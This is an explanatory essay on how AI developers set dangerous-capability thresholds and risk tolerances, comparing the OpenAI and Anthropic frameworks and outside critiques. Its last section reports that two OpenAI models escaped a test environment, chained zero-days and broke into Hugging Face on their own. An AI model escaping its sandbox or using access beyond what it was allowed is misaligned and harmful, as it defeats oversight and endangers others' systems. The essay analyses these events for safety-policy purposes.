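# How much risk an AI developer should accept when a model may have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold

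## Capability thresholds and the decision they are meant to settle

A capability threshold is a specified level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer has promised to add stronger safeguards or to halt. One common threshold is the ability to help a person with little training make a known biological weapon. Developers set out these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the dangerous capabilities they watch for and what they will do when a model has them. The decision is clear when a model is far below or far above a threshold, but models now often fall near one, where tests do not show whether the model has crossed it.

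In August 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, spent a few days internally testing Astra, a model it had not yet released. It concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems with no human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

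OpenAI did not claim to have shown either, but it still paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and tightened protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. It also set monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions, and planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations. It did not announce that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

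### The if-then structure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the principle behind its framework as "conditional, or if-then, commitments" (Anthropic 2026). If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the developer brings in stricter safeguards. The commitments are conditional because nobody knows in advance which model will gain which ability. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic asked readers to imagine a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A manufacturer would need to check each car for new powers and have a plan for what to do if it found one.

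OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the steps in some detail. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 text in late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). For biological weapons the procedure runs roughly like this:

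1. OpenAI works out how the harm could come about. Here the worry is that terrorists outside any state would attack more often, using agents already known to science.
2. It describes the ability that would make this possible. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would give them.
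3. It runs automated tests, each with a score fixed beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. If the results call for more evidence, slower "deep dives" follow, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.
5. If the model has crossed, the group judges whether the safeguards bring the danger down far enough, and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision.

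At the High threshold, safeguards must be in place before release. At Critical, they must also cover development, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The question can therefore come up several times for one model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review each time a model advances a stage, from sandboxed research to use by employees, then to use by outside customers.

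The August verdict on Astra does not fit neatly into step 4. "Cannot rule out" is not a finding either way on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and a request for more research leaves open what to do in the meantime. The 2025 text partly addresses this by having OpenAI start work on safeguards before any formal finding when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold. But "appears likely" is a stricter condition than "cannot rule out", and a model with a one-in-twenty chance of being over the threshold would meet only the second.

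Developers still have good reason to fix thresholds beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without them decisions become more ad hoc and trade-offs harder to weigh. It adds that some protections take a long time to build, so a developer that waits for the danger to appear will start too late.

### From one policy to a dozen

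Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It drew on ideas from the researcher Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2023) modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 covered systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed its best model at the time at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be of practical use to an attacker. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy and sustain itself. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever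 it could not meet the safeguards required for a model's level.

Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the comparison with biosafety has a weak point. The highest biosafety levels are for existing pathogens that scientists can study, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built, so Anthropic put off defining level 4 and above.

OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Google DeepMind came third, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and the company's page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, dates the first version to 17 May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

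By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares. All twelve describe safeguards for models they release. Nine, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, use capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Eight of the twelve name conditions under which they would halt development. Amazon and xAI do not, though both set conditions for holding back a release.

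Lawmakers have taken up the idea too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The early adopters have been revising their texts. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One reason was that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

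### Three things that a threshold can measure

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. People often confuse it with two other kinds of threshold that are in use or under discussion.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing power used to train a model. This amount is easy to measure, and models trained with more computing power have so far tended to be more capable. But better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and a very large model may have only harmless skills. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

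A risk threshold concerns how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Aviation regulators, for instance, set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because they have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such record, and the harm they fear most would come through human choices that are hard to model. The Forum regards risk thresholds as the most direct basis for a decision but also the hardest to apply at present.

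Capability thresholds became the usual compromise because they are more closely tied to harm than computing power is, and easier to test than the probability of harm. But they leave out the circumstances in which a model is deployed. Suppose two companies hold identical models, and one lets anybody download the weights while the other serves a hundred vetted hospitals. Both models would fall on the same side of any capability threshold, but their risks would differ greatly.

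According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants shared industry limits based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next stretch of text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity falls between computing power and dangerous capability as a measure, because it tracks general ability but gives little information about any particular weapon or attack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that the score misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

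The frameworks' vocabulary has added to the confusion. OpenAI's 2023 text graded models by "risk level" from Low to Critical, but defined those levels mostly by what a model could do. OpenAI then scored each model before and after safeguards, and allowed release only if the score after safeguards was Medium or below. The same scale therefore covered both what a model could do and how well the safeguards contained it. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), published by the UK government that autumn, has a similar problem, because its "risk thresholds" limit acceptable risk but are also linked to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 version is clearer because it puts the capability, the harm that might follow and the required safeguards in separate columns. A safeguard can then lower the risk without changing the finding about what the model can do.

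### What remains, and what is tolerable

Many capability thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than without it. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 6% could do it with the model's help, the uplift is four percentage points, or a threefold increase. The figure depends on the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. Anthropic's first policy used search engines and textbooks. Anthropic deliberately excluded other companies' language models, reasoning that a competitor's dangerous product does not excuse its own.

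Residual risk is the risk of severe harm that remains once safeguards are in place. It is never zero, because filters miss things and thieves sometimes get past security. OpenAI's procedure calls for assessing residual risk before release. The UK government likewise advised companies to reassess risk after adding safeguards, because the measures they had agreed beforehand might not be enough.

Risk tolerance is the most residual risk that a developer, a regulator or a society will accept. Choosing a threshold sensibly requires choosing a tolerance first. Frameworks have tended to express tolerance in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) promises to keep risks "below acceptable levels", and OpenAI undertakes to "sufficiently minimize" them. An outsider can't tell from either phrase how much risk is too much. Some writers have proposed numbers instead.

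### Two questions and two kinds of error

For some models, the evidence neither shows that they have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold nor rules it out. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high.

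Inside the band, a developer faces two questions that are easily confused: whether the model has crossed the line, and how much risk is acceptable while nobody knows. More testing could help OpenAI find out whether Astra could break into hardened systems unaided, but it couldn't settle how much risk OpenAI should accept during the testing. Suppose two officials agree that a model has a one-in-five chance of being over a threshold for biological weapons. One would release it with ordinary protections because it is probably safe and researchers would benefit. The other would hold it back because one in five is far too high when the outcome might be mass death. They agree on the evidence but differ in their tolerance for risk and in how much they value the model's benefits.

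Either official could turn out to be wrong, and the two errors have quite different consequences:

| | Stronger safeguards applied | Stronger safeguards not applied |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has crossed the threshold** | Right call; some residual risk remains | Miss: a dangerous ability without the protection it calls for |
| **Model has not crossed** | False alarm: cost and delay without the expected benefit | Right call |

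Failing to detect that a model has crossed a threshold could lead to very large harms, though only if someone misuses the model or the model acts harmfully on its own. OpenAI counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as severe harm.

Each false alarm does less harm than a missed crossing, but the harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems against attack. Anthropic noticed that when it applied safeguards to models that might have crossed a threshold, its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same. Safeguards built in response to a false alarm can still be useful if the developer's next model does cross the threshold.

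OpenAI says it aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". High precision means that a model the tests flag has usually crossed the threshold. High recall means that the tests flag most of the models that have crossed it. Any given test involves a trade-off between the two, because lowering the score at which it flags a model catches more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones. Where to set that score depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to flag a harmless one, which is again a question of risk tolerance.

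The developer chooses the column of the table, but the row is a fact about the model that the developer may discover late or not at all. OpenAI took a little over three weeks to decide about Astra. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk, but the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

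## Choosing an acceptable level of risk and turning it into a threshold

In most hazardous industries, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it measures any. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual order of work as planning, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks, with the criteria for acceptable risk set during planning.

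AI developers have mostly started by identifying dangerous abilities and the safeguards for them, without first setting an acceptable level of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noted that developers seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely it was to do so. A threshold chosen this way may be too strict, because attackers might never obtain the model or society might strengthen its defences. It may also be too lax if more people are trying to cause harm than the developer assumed.

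### Four grounds for accepting a risk

One option is an absolute cap, a fixed limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. An activity that exceeds the cap must become safer or stop, however profitable it is. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages. A cap measures the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, so a developer is less likely to spend heavily on reducing one danger while neglecting another that could kill as many people. It leaves engineers free to find the cheapest way to meet the limit. And a company that has set its limit in advance can't wait until it sees a high risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

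The risk is hard to estimate because AI lacks the long records that aviation has. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A cap on risk also gives the company a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, which would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate.

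British safety law offers a test that can work in a field like AI, where nobody can estimate the total risk. Under the rule of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. The rule goes back to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and nuclear, aerospace and shipping bodies have since adopted it. A filter that costs £3 million a year and prevents harm worth £2 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but an ALARP assessor could well decide that the cost is not grossly higher and require the filter. The assessor only has to compare the cost and benefit of one more safeguard, so the test doesn't depend on an estimate of the total risk.

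Critics call ALARP vague, and some say that it breeds excessive caution and stifles innovation. In AI, the vagueness could just as easily favour the developer. The main drawback of adding a safeguard is often delay, and a company racing a rival will count a month's delay as a large loss. ALARP also sets no maximum level of risk. A developer that adopts the best practicable safeguards satisfies it even if a large chance of mass death remains. ALARP therefore works better alongside a fixed maximum than as a substitute for one.

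Developers can also look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. If attackers can already get the same help from a free model, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. It makes less sense for new dangers, such as a model escaping human control. They also want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

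The main objection concerns the baseline, which could be a world without AI, a world with the company's own older models, or a world with everything its competitors sell. Suppose ten releases by various companies each raise the chance of a successful attack by 10% over what it was just before that release. Each company can call its own contribution small, but after all ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. A baseline that includes models competitors are expected to release is even worse, because each company can then justify being reckless by saying the others will be.

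Fixing the baseline to one year stops this drift. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biology and measures gains in its own research speed against its researchers' 2024 baseline. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for help in designing new biological or chemical weapons. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated, so by 2030 a model could show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 while adding nothing to what anyone could download for free.

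The remaining approach is to weigh risk against benefit. A model that speeds up vaccine research might justify a risk that a model for writing advertisements would not. Shipping regulators have tried to quantify this tradeoff. They calculated aviation's benefit for each death it risks, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery doesn't become company revenue. Weighing risk against benefit may also be unfair, since the people who would die in an attack may have gained little from the model. A developer that does the weighing also has a conflict of interest, because it is judging its own product.

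Some safety guidance says that benefits can't justify a risk above the limit at which risks become unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues read this as a rule for applying an existing limit. Whoever sets the limit should consider the benefits, and can choose a higher limit for a more valuable activity.

### Figures from nuclear power and aviation

Several industries have put numbers on acceptable risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, risk must be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

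Regulators arrived at figures like these in fairly rough ways. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry or country, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to the same 1 in a million a year.

They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances is among the most lenient, and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is among the strictest. The Swiss already consider the risk unacceptable at a probability a thousand times lower than the one the British accept. An AI developer that wanted to adopt an existing limit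 would first have to choose which one.

The risk limit would then need a unit. Nuclear risk is measured per year of reactor operation and aviation risk per flight hour, but AI has no obvious equivalent. A limit of a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe per conversation would match the number used in aviation, but it would allow a service with a billion conversations a day to cause, on average, one catastrophe every day.

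The boundaries other industries use to measure risk are also hard to apply to AI. American nuclear rules look at individuals within one mile of a plant and at the population within 50 miles, but a model's victims could live anywhere. An annual limit suits a company's planning cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside the period the developer assessed. The right limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about their sum. To keep the same total risk, a developer with separate caps for biology and cyberattacks would likewise have to make each one stricter than a single cap covering both.

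The number of possible deaths also matters. The British nuclear figure concerns the death of one person, while AI frameworks are mainly about events that kill thousands. Some regulators become much stricter as the death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion per year.

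Risk estimates in aviation and nuclear power also rest mostly on parts that engineers can test. The risk from an AI model depends partly on attackers, who choose whether to try and can look for the weakest safeguard. The number of attackers can jump after a war or a widely reported attack. Even a perfect understanding of the model would not tell a developer how attackers will behave, so part of the probability of harm would remain unknown.

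### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk figures without relying on them for every decision. A developer, or ideally a regulator, first defines a risk threshold. The developer then builds risk models, which trace the steps from something a model can do to people being hurt. AI has too many uses for a complete set of risk models, so they advise starting with a few important scenarios. The developer uses these to work out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the risk threshold, and sets the capability threshold at that level. The developer also works out which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

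The developer judges each new model mainly by the capability threshold, which is easier to test. American nuclear regulation provides a precedent, since officials use broad safety goals to judge whether plants in general need a new requirement.

The risk estimate can still affect decisions directly. If it exceeds the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. But Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them, as long as the estimates remain unreliable. They accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates, because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates.

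That exception undoes some of the method's intended benefit, because a company that wants to release a model will seldom struggle to find reasons to distrust an unwelcome estimate. Another worry is that a capability threshold derived from a bad estimate is also bad, but looks more exact than it is. The best reply is that the developer makes its guesses once, before any product is waiting for approval, and critics can see them.

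### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose terrorists make 20 attempts a year to build and use a biological weapon. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each success kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 20 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 200 deaths a year. Most years would have no deaths, but about once in 50 years an attack would kill 10,000 people.

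The developer decides that it will accept 20 added expected deaths a year. It can then work out how far its model may raise an attacker's chance of success:

allowed rise = tolerance ÷ (attempts × deaths per success × share of the added risk that gets past safeguards)

With no safeguards, all of the added risk gets through, so the allowed rise in the chance of success is 20 ÷ (20 × 10,000 × 1) = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. This would take the chance from 0.1% to 0.11%, a 1.1-fold uplift. If safeguards stop 90% of the added risk, the same limit on the toll allows a rise ten times as large. The chance may then rise by 0.1 percentage points to 0.2%, a 2-fold uplift.

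The calculation produces two capability thresholds. Below a 1.1-fold uplift, the developer can release the model without special protection. Between 1.1-fold and 2-fold, it needs the safeguards, and above 2-fold, it has to delay release until it has better ones. Published frameworks have roughly the same structure, but here the thresholds come from a stated risk tolerance.

The number of attempts is the hardest figure for a developer to find out. The table shows what happens if it is ten times lower or higher and nothing else changes.

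| Attempts a year | Expected deaths without the model | Allowed rise, no safeguards | Allowed rise, safeguards stop 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.1 points (2-fold) | 1 point (11-fold) |
| 20 | 200 | 0.01 points (1.1-fold) | 0.1 points (2-fold) |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.001 points (1.01-fold) | 0.01 points (1.1-fold) |

A tenfold error in the estimated number of attackers moves the threshold as far as a safeguard that stops 90% of the added risk. A developer that believes there are 2 attempts a year will release a model with a 2-fold uplift and no special safeguards. If there are really 200 attempts, the model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year, 100 times what the developer meant to accept. An error in the estimated deaths per successful attempt has the same effect, and the two errors multiply.

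The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts, but some people might try only because a model could help them. If the model raises the chance of success to 0.11%, which is within the limit, but doubles the attempts to 40, the expected toll rises from 200 to 440. That increase of 240 is twelve times the tolerance.

The tolerance also looks high next to limits in other industries. Twenty expected deaths a year, at 10,000 per attack, means one extra successful attack every 500 years. Under the British limit for dangerous substances, an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable at a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. The invented developer is accepting an event ten times as deadly and twenty times as likely. To hold the added chance of such an attack to 1 in a million a year, it could allow an uplift of only 1.00005-fold. Almost any model that could explain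 a laboratory technique might exceed that. A developer with a strict cap would therefore have to rely almost entirely on its safeguards, or give up useful biology capabilities along with the dangerous ones.

These uplifts are also too small to measure directly. A trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 0.11% from one of 0.1%, by the standard formula with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It would need about 23,500 in each group to distinguish 0.2% from 0.1%. No laboratory is going to run a trial of either size, so any threshold derived from a risk tolerance will have to refer to something easier to observe, such as whether novices can complete one difficult step. The developer then needs a further argument that success at this step is a good proxy for success at the whole attack.

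### What the frameworks say instead

None of the major developers' frameworks contains a calculation like this. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but gives no figure for the probability. Its Safety Advisory Group considers how capable the model is, how the harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and how much risk other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are enough.

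"Minimize" sounds like ALARP, and OpenAI also brings in marginal risk by considering other companies' models. But the decision depends on "sufficiently", which OpenAI does not define. It uses the same phrase for its High threshold in biology, where the concern is attacks with known agents, and for its Critical threshold, where it warns of millions of deaths. Critical models must have stricter safeguards, but OpenAI does not say how much lower the remaining chance of disaster should be. Under a rule as steep as the Dutch one, a disaster that killed a thousand times as many people would have to be a million times less likely.

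In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic instead recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" about the risk at each capability threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, for example, the argument should show that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a test of marginal risk, and "significantly" has the same weakness as "sufficiently". Anthropic concedes that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

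Anthropic promises a Risk Report for its own models every three to six months. Each report must estimate the absolute risk remaining from each threat after safeguards, then give a "risk-benefit determination" that explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks. The policy sets no scale for the benefits and no limit for the risk, so readers will be able to follow the reasoning but not check the conclusion against a figure fixed beforehand.

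The policy partly addresses the problem of many small increments. If Anthropic believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and defends its own models partly by arguing that they add little to it, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. These disclosures would make the total risk harder to ignore, though they would not stop the increments from adding up.

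The companies also disagree about which harms count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' texts. In that comparison, xAI's line for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Meta listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that killed 500 people would cross xAI's line but not OpenAI's.

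### How outsiders have judged the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company scored 0% if it did not mention a practice, 25% if it covered the practice in part, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

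Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score at 8%. Scores for setting a risk tolerance were even lower. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

Most companies received some credit for describing unacceptable outcomes in words, and Meta scored 75% on that criterion. Scores were much lower for numerical tolerances. No company combined a severity with a probability, and none explained how it had chosen its tolerance or whether it had asked the public. Several companies gave the equivalent of the death figure in the invented example, but none gave the equivalent of its tolerance. No company stated how much misuse its safeguards had to stop, for example by setting a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

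These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a company that broke its fine promises would still do well, while one with careful private procedures would do badly if its public document was short. A company could also earn marks for having a threshold even if it was far too high. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and some of the scoring required judgement. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's Risk Reports.

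Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for the part that includes risk tolerance. They suggest that companies can borrow committees and audits from banks or nuclear operators, whereas suitable methods for setting and applying an AI risk tolerance may not exist yet. If so, reluctance only partly explains the low scores for tolerance. But a company doesn't need a new method to explain how it chose its tolerance, or to ask the public about it.

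Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a harsher criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, though the views are the writers' own. They reviewed five frameworks in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They write that none stated the level of residual risk the company would accept or set out a plan to quantify its estimates.

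Collman and colleagues found the closest example in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which let the company keep developing a model that still rated "High" after safeguards. They count this as a statement of acceptable risk, in words rather than numbers, and consider the risk far too high. They want each company to publish its estimates of the total risk, the chance that its tests miss something and the reliability of its safeguards, along with the residual risk it is willing to accept, and to explain how it reached each number. Where knowledge is poor, the numbers should show wide uncertainty. They add that NASA, among others, often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

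Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a number largely so that critics can attack it, because people can't dispute a figure that nobody has stated. They also suspect that an honest figure would look so bad that companies have a strong incentive not to calculate one, since they believe superintelligence built today would most likely end in disaster. But the case for publishing numbers holds just as well for somebody who thinks the danger is small and would like to see the evidence.

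The stronger objection is that such numbers may be almost worthless. In the invented example, a tenfold error in one input moved the limit from a 2-fold uplift to a 1.1-fold uplift, and real estimates could easily be off by more. A company could also pick convenient inputs and present the result as science. But the limit depends heavily on how many people attempt an attack, which governments may know more about than developers do. Calculating a limit therefore gives developers a reason to ask governments, which they lack if their framework only commits them to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

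## Why the wording of a threshold leaves its edge open

Even after deciding how much risk to accept, a developer has to put its threshold into words. Most developers use ordinary words, which create doubt that no test can remove. Suppose a threshold covers models that can break into "many" computer systems, and the developer knows exactly which twelve systems its new model can break into. Two honest readers with all the facts about the model can still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

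A threshold such as "can break into many systems" is vague because "many" has no agreed lower limit. This differs from uncertainty about what the model can do, which better tests can reduce. If the threshold were ten systems and the developer had tried the model on only three, it could find out whether the model had crossed by trying more. The vagueness goes away only when somebody decides what "many" will mean, and any decision looks a little arbitrary, since a model that can break into twelve systems is hardly safer than one that can break into thirteen.

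Other phrases are ambiguous, meaning they have two or more meanings and the writer probably had one in mind. A developer can fix an ambiguity by saying which meaning it intended. Real disputes tend to mix problems of wording with missing facts about the model. One way to identify the part that comes from the wording is to ask whether people would still disagree if they knew everything about the model.

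### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI intends its capability thresholds to describe "concretely" what a model could do or help somebody do. A model can reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in two ways. The first is to find zero-days "of all severity levels" and build working exploits for them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". Almost every term in those phrases has more than one reasonable reading.

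Security specialists usually grade a software flaw by how much damage an attacker could do with it. OpenAI's phrase "all severity levels" is best read as requiring exploits up to the gravest level. Read literally, it would put a model that found only the gravest flaws below the threshold, which can't be what OpenAI meant. But the wording doesn't specify whether one exploit at the gravest level is enough or whether the model must produce them regularly.

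If a threshold refers to a model that can break into "many" systems, "many" could mean five or fifty, and it is also unclear what counts as one system. A single flaw in popular software might open ten thousand companies to attack. Someone counting companies would call that many systems, while someone counting programs would call it one.

"Hardened" is even more difficult to define. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so the Critical threshold presumably involves better defences, but OpenAI gives no standard for either. People also tend to apply the word more narrowly after a successful attack. Suppose a bank follows every recommended practice but has forgotten one old server, and a model gets in through it. One reader might conclude that the model can defeat a hardened target, while another might conclude that the bank was never hardened. If a successful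 break-in always counts as evidence of weak defences, no model will ever meet the threshold.

Even an attack "without human intervention" can't start until people connect the model to its tools, choose the task and start the run. Somebody might also restart the model after a crash or approve a step halfway through. Logs could record exactly what people did, but an evaluator reading them still wouldn't know which of those actions OpenAI would count as intervention.

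The second route is for a model to devise and carry out "novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The wording doesn't mention "many" systems or severity levels here, so a single impressive operation might come closer to meeting it, depending largely on what counts as novel. Most attacks combine known techniques, so a strict reader could say that almost none are novel. OpenAI gives some guidance in its description of the associated risk, where its examples of novel operations include those that use new zero-days.

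OpenAI has paraphrased the first route more loosely. When it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, OpenAI said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The paraphrase leaves out "all severity levels" and "critical" systems. It also seems to allow a person to guide some of the steps, which "without human intervention" does not. This was a summary for the public and not an amendment, but a company that judged models by the summary would decide sooner that one had crossed the threshold than a company that used the original wording.

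### Had the Hugging Face models already crossed it?

These readings began to matter in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet and then broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High, the level below Critical. If either model was in fact Critical, OpenAI's promise to halt further development applied.

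Several outside experts thought that the models had crossed the threshold, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading would put the models over the threshold. He pointed out that they had worked on their own over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and chained several zero-days together.

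Johnson also gave the best argument against his own reading, which is that the exploits might not have covered "all severity levels". He said a model might first have to demonstrate a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of a computer's operating system. A defender of OpenAI could add that OpenAI's own test environment and one outside company are hardly "many" systems, and that a company that hosts AI models may not be a "critical" system in the way a power grid is.

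Those replies work fairly well against the first route but less well against the second. The models used newly discovered flaws to attack a real company, which matches one of OpenAI's examples of a novel operation, and they worked for days without direction. Someone who denies that they met the threshold by the second route would have to argue that the targets were not hardened, that only the attack's components were novel, or that one operation doesn't show a general ability. Any of these could be right. The first is partly a factual question, which investigating Hugging Face's defences could help answer. The others depend mostly on what OpenAI meant.

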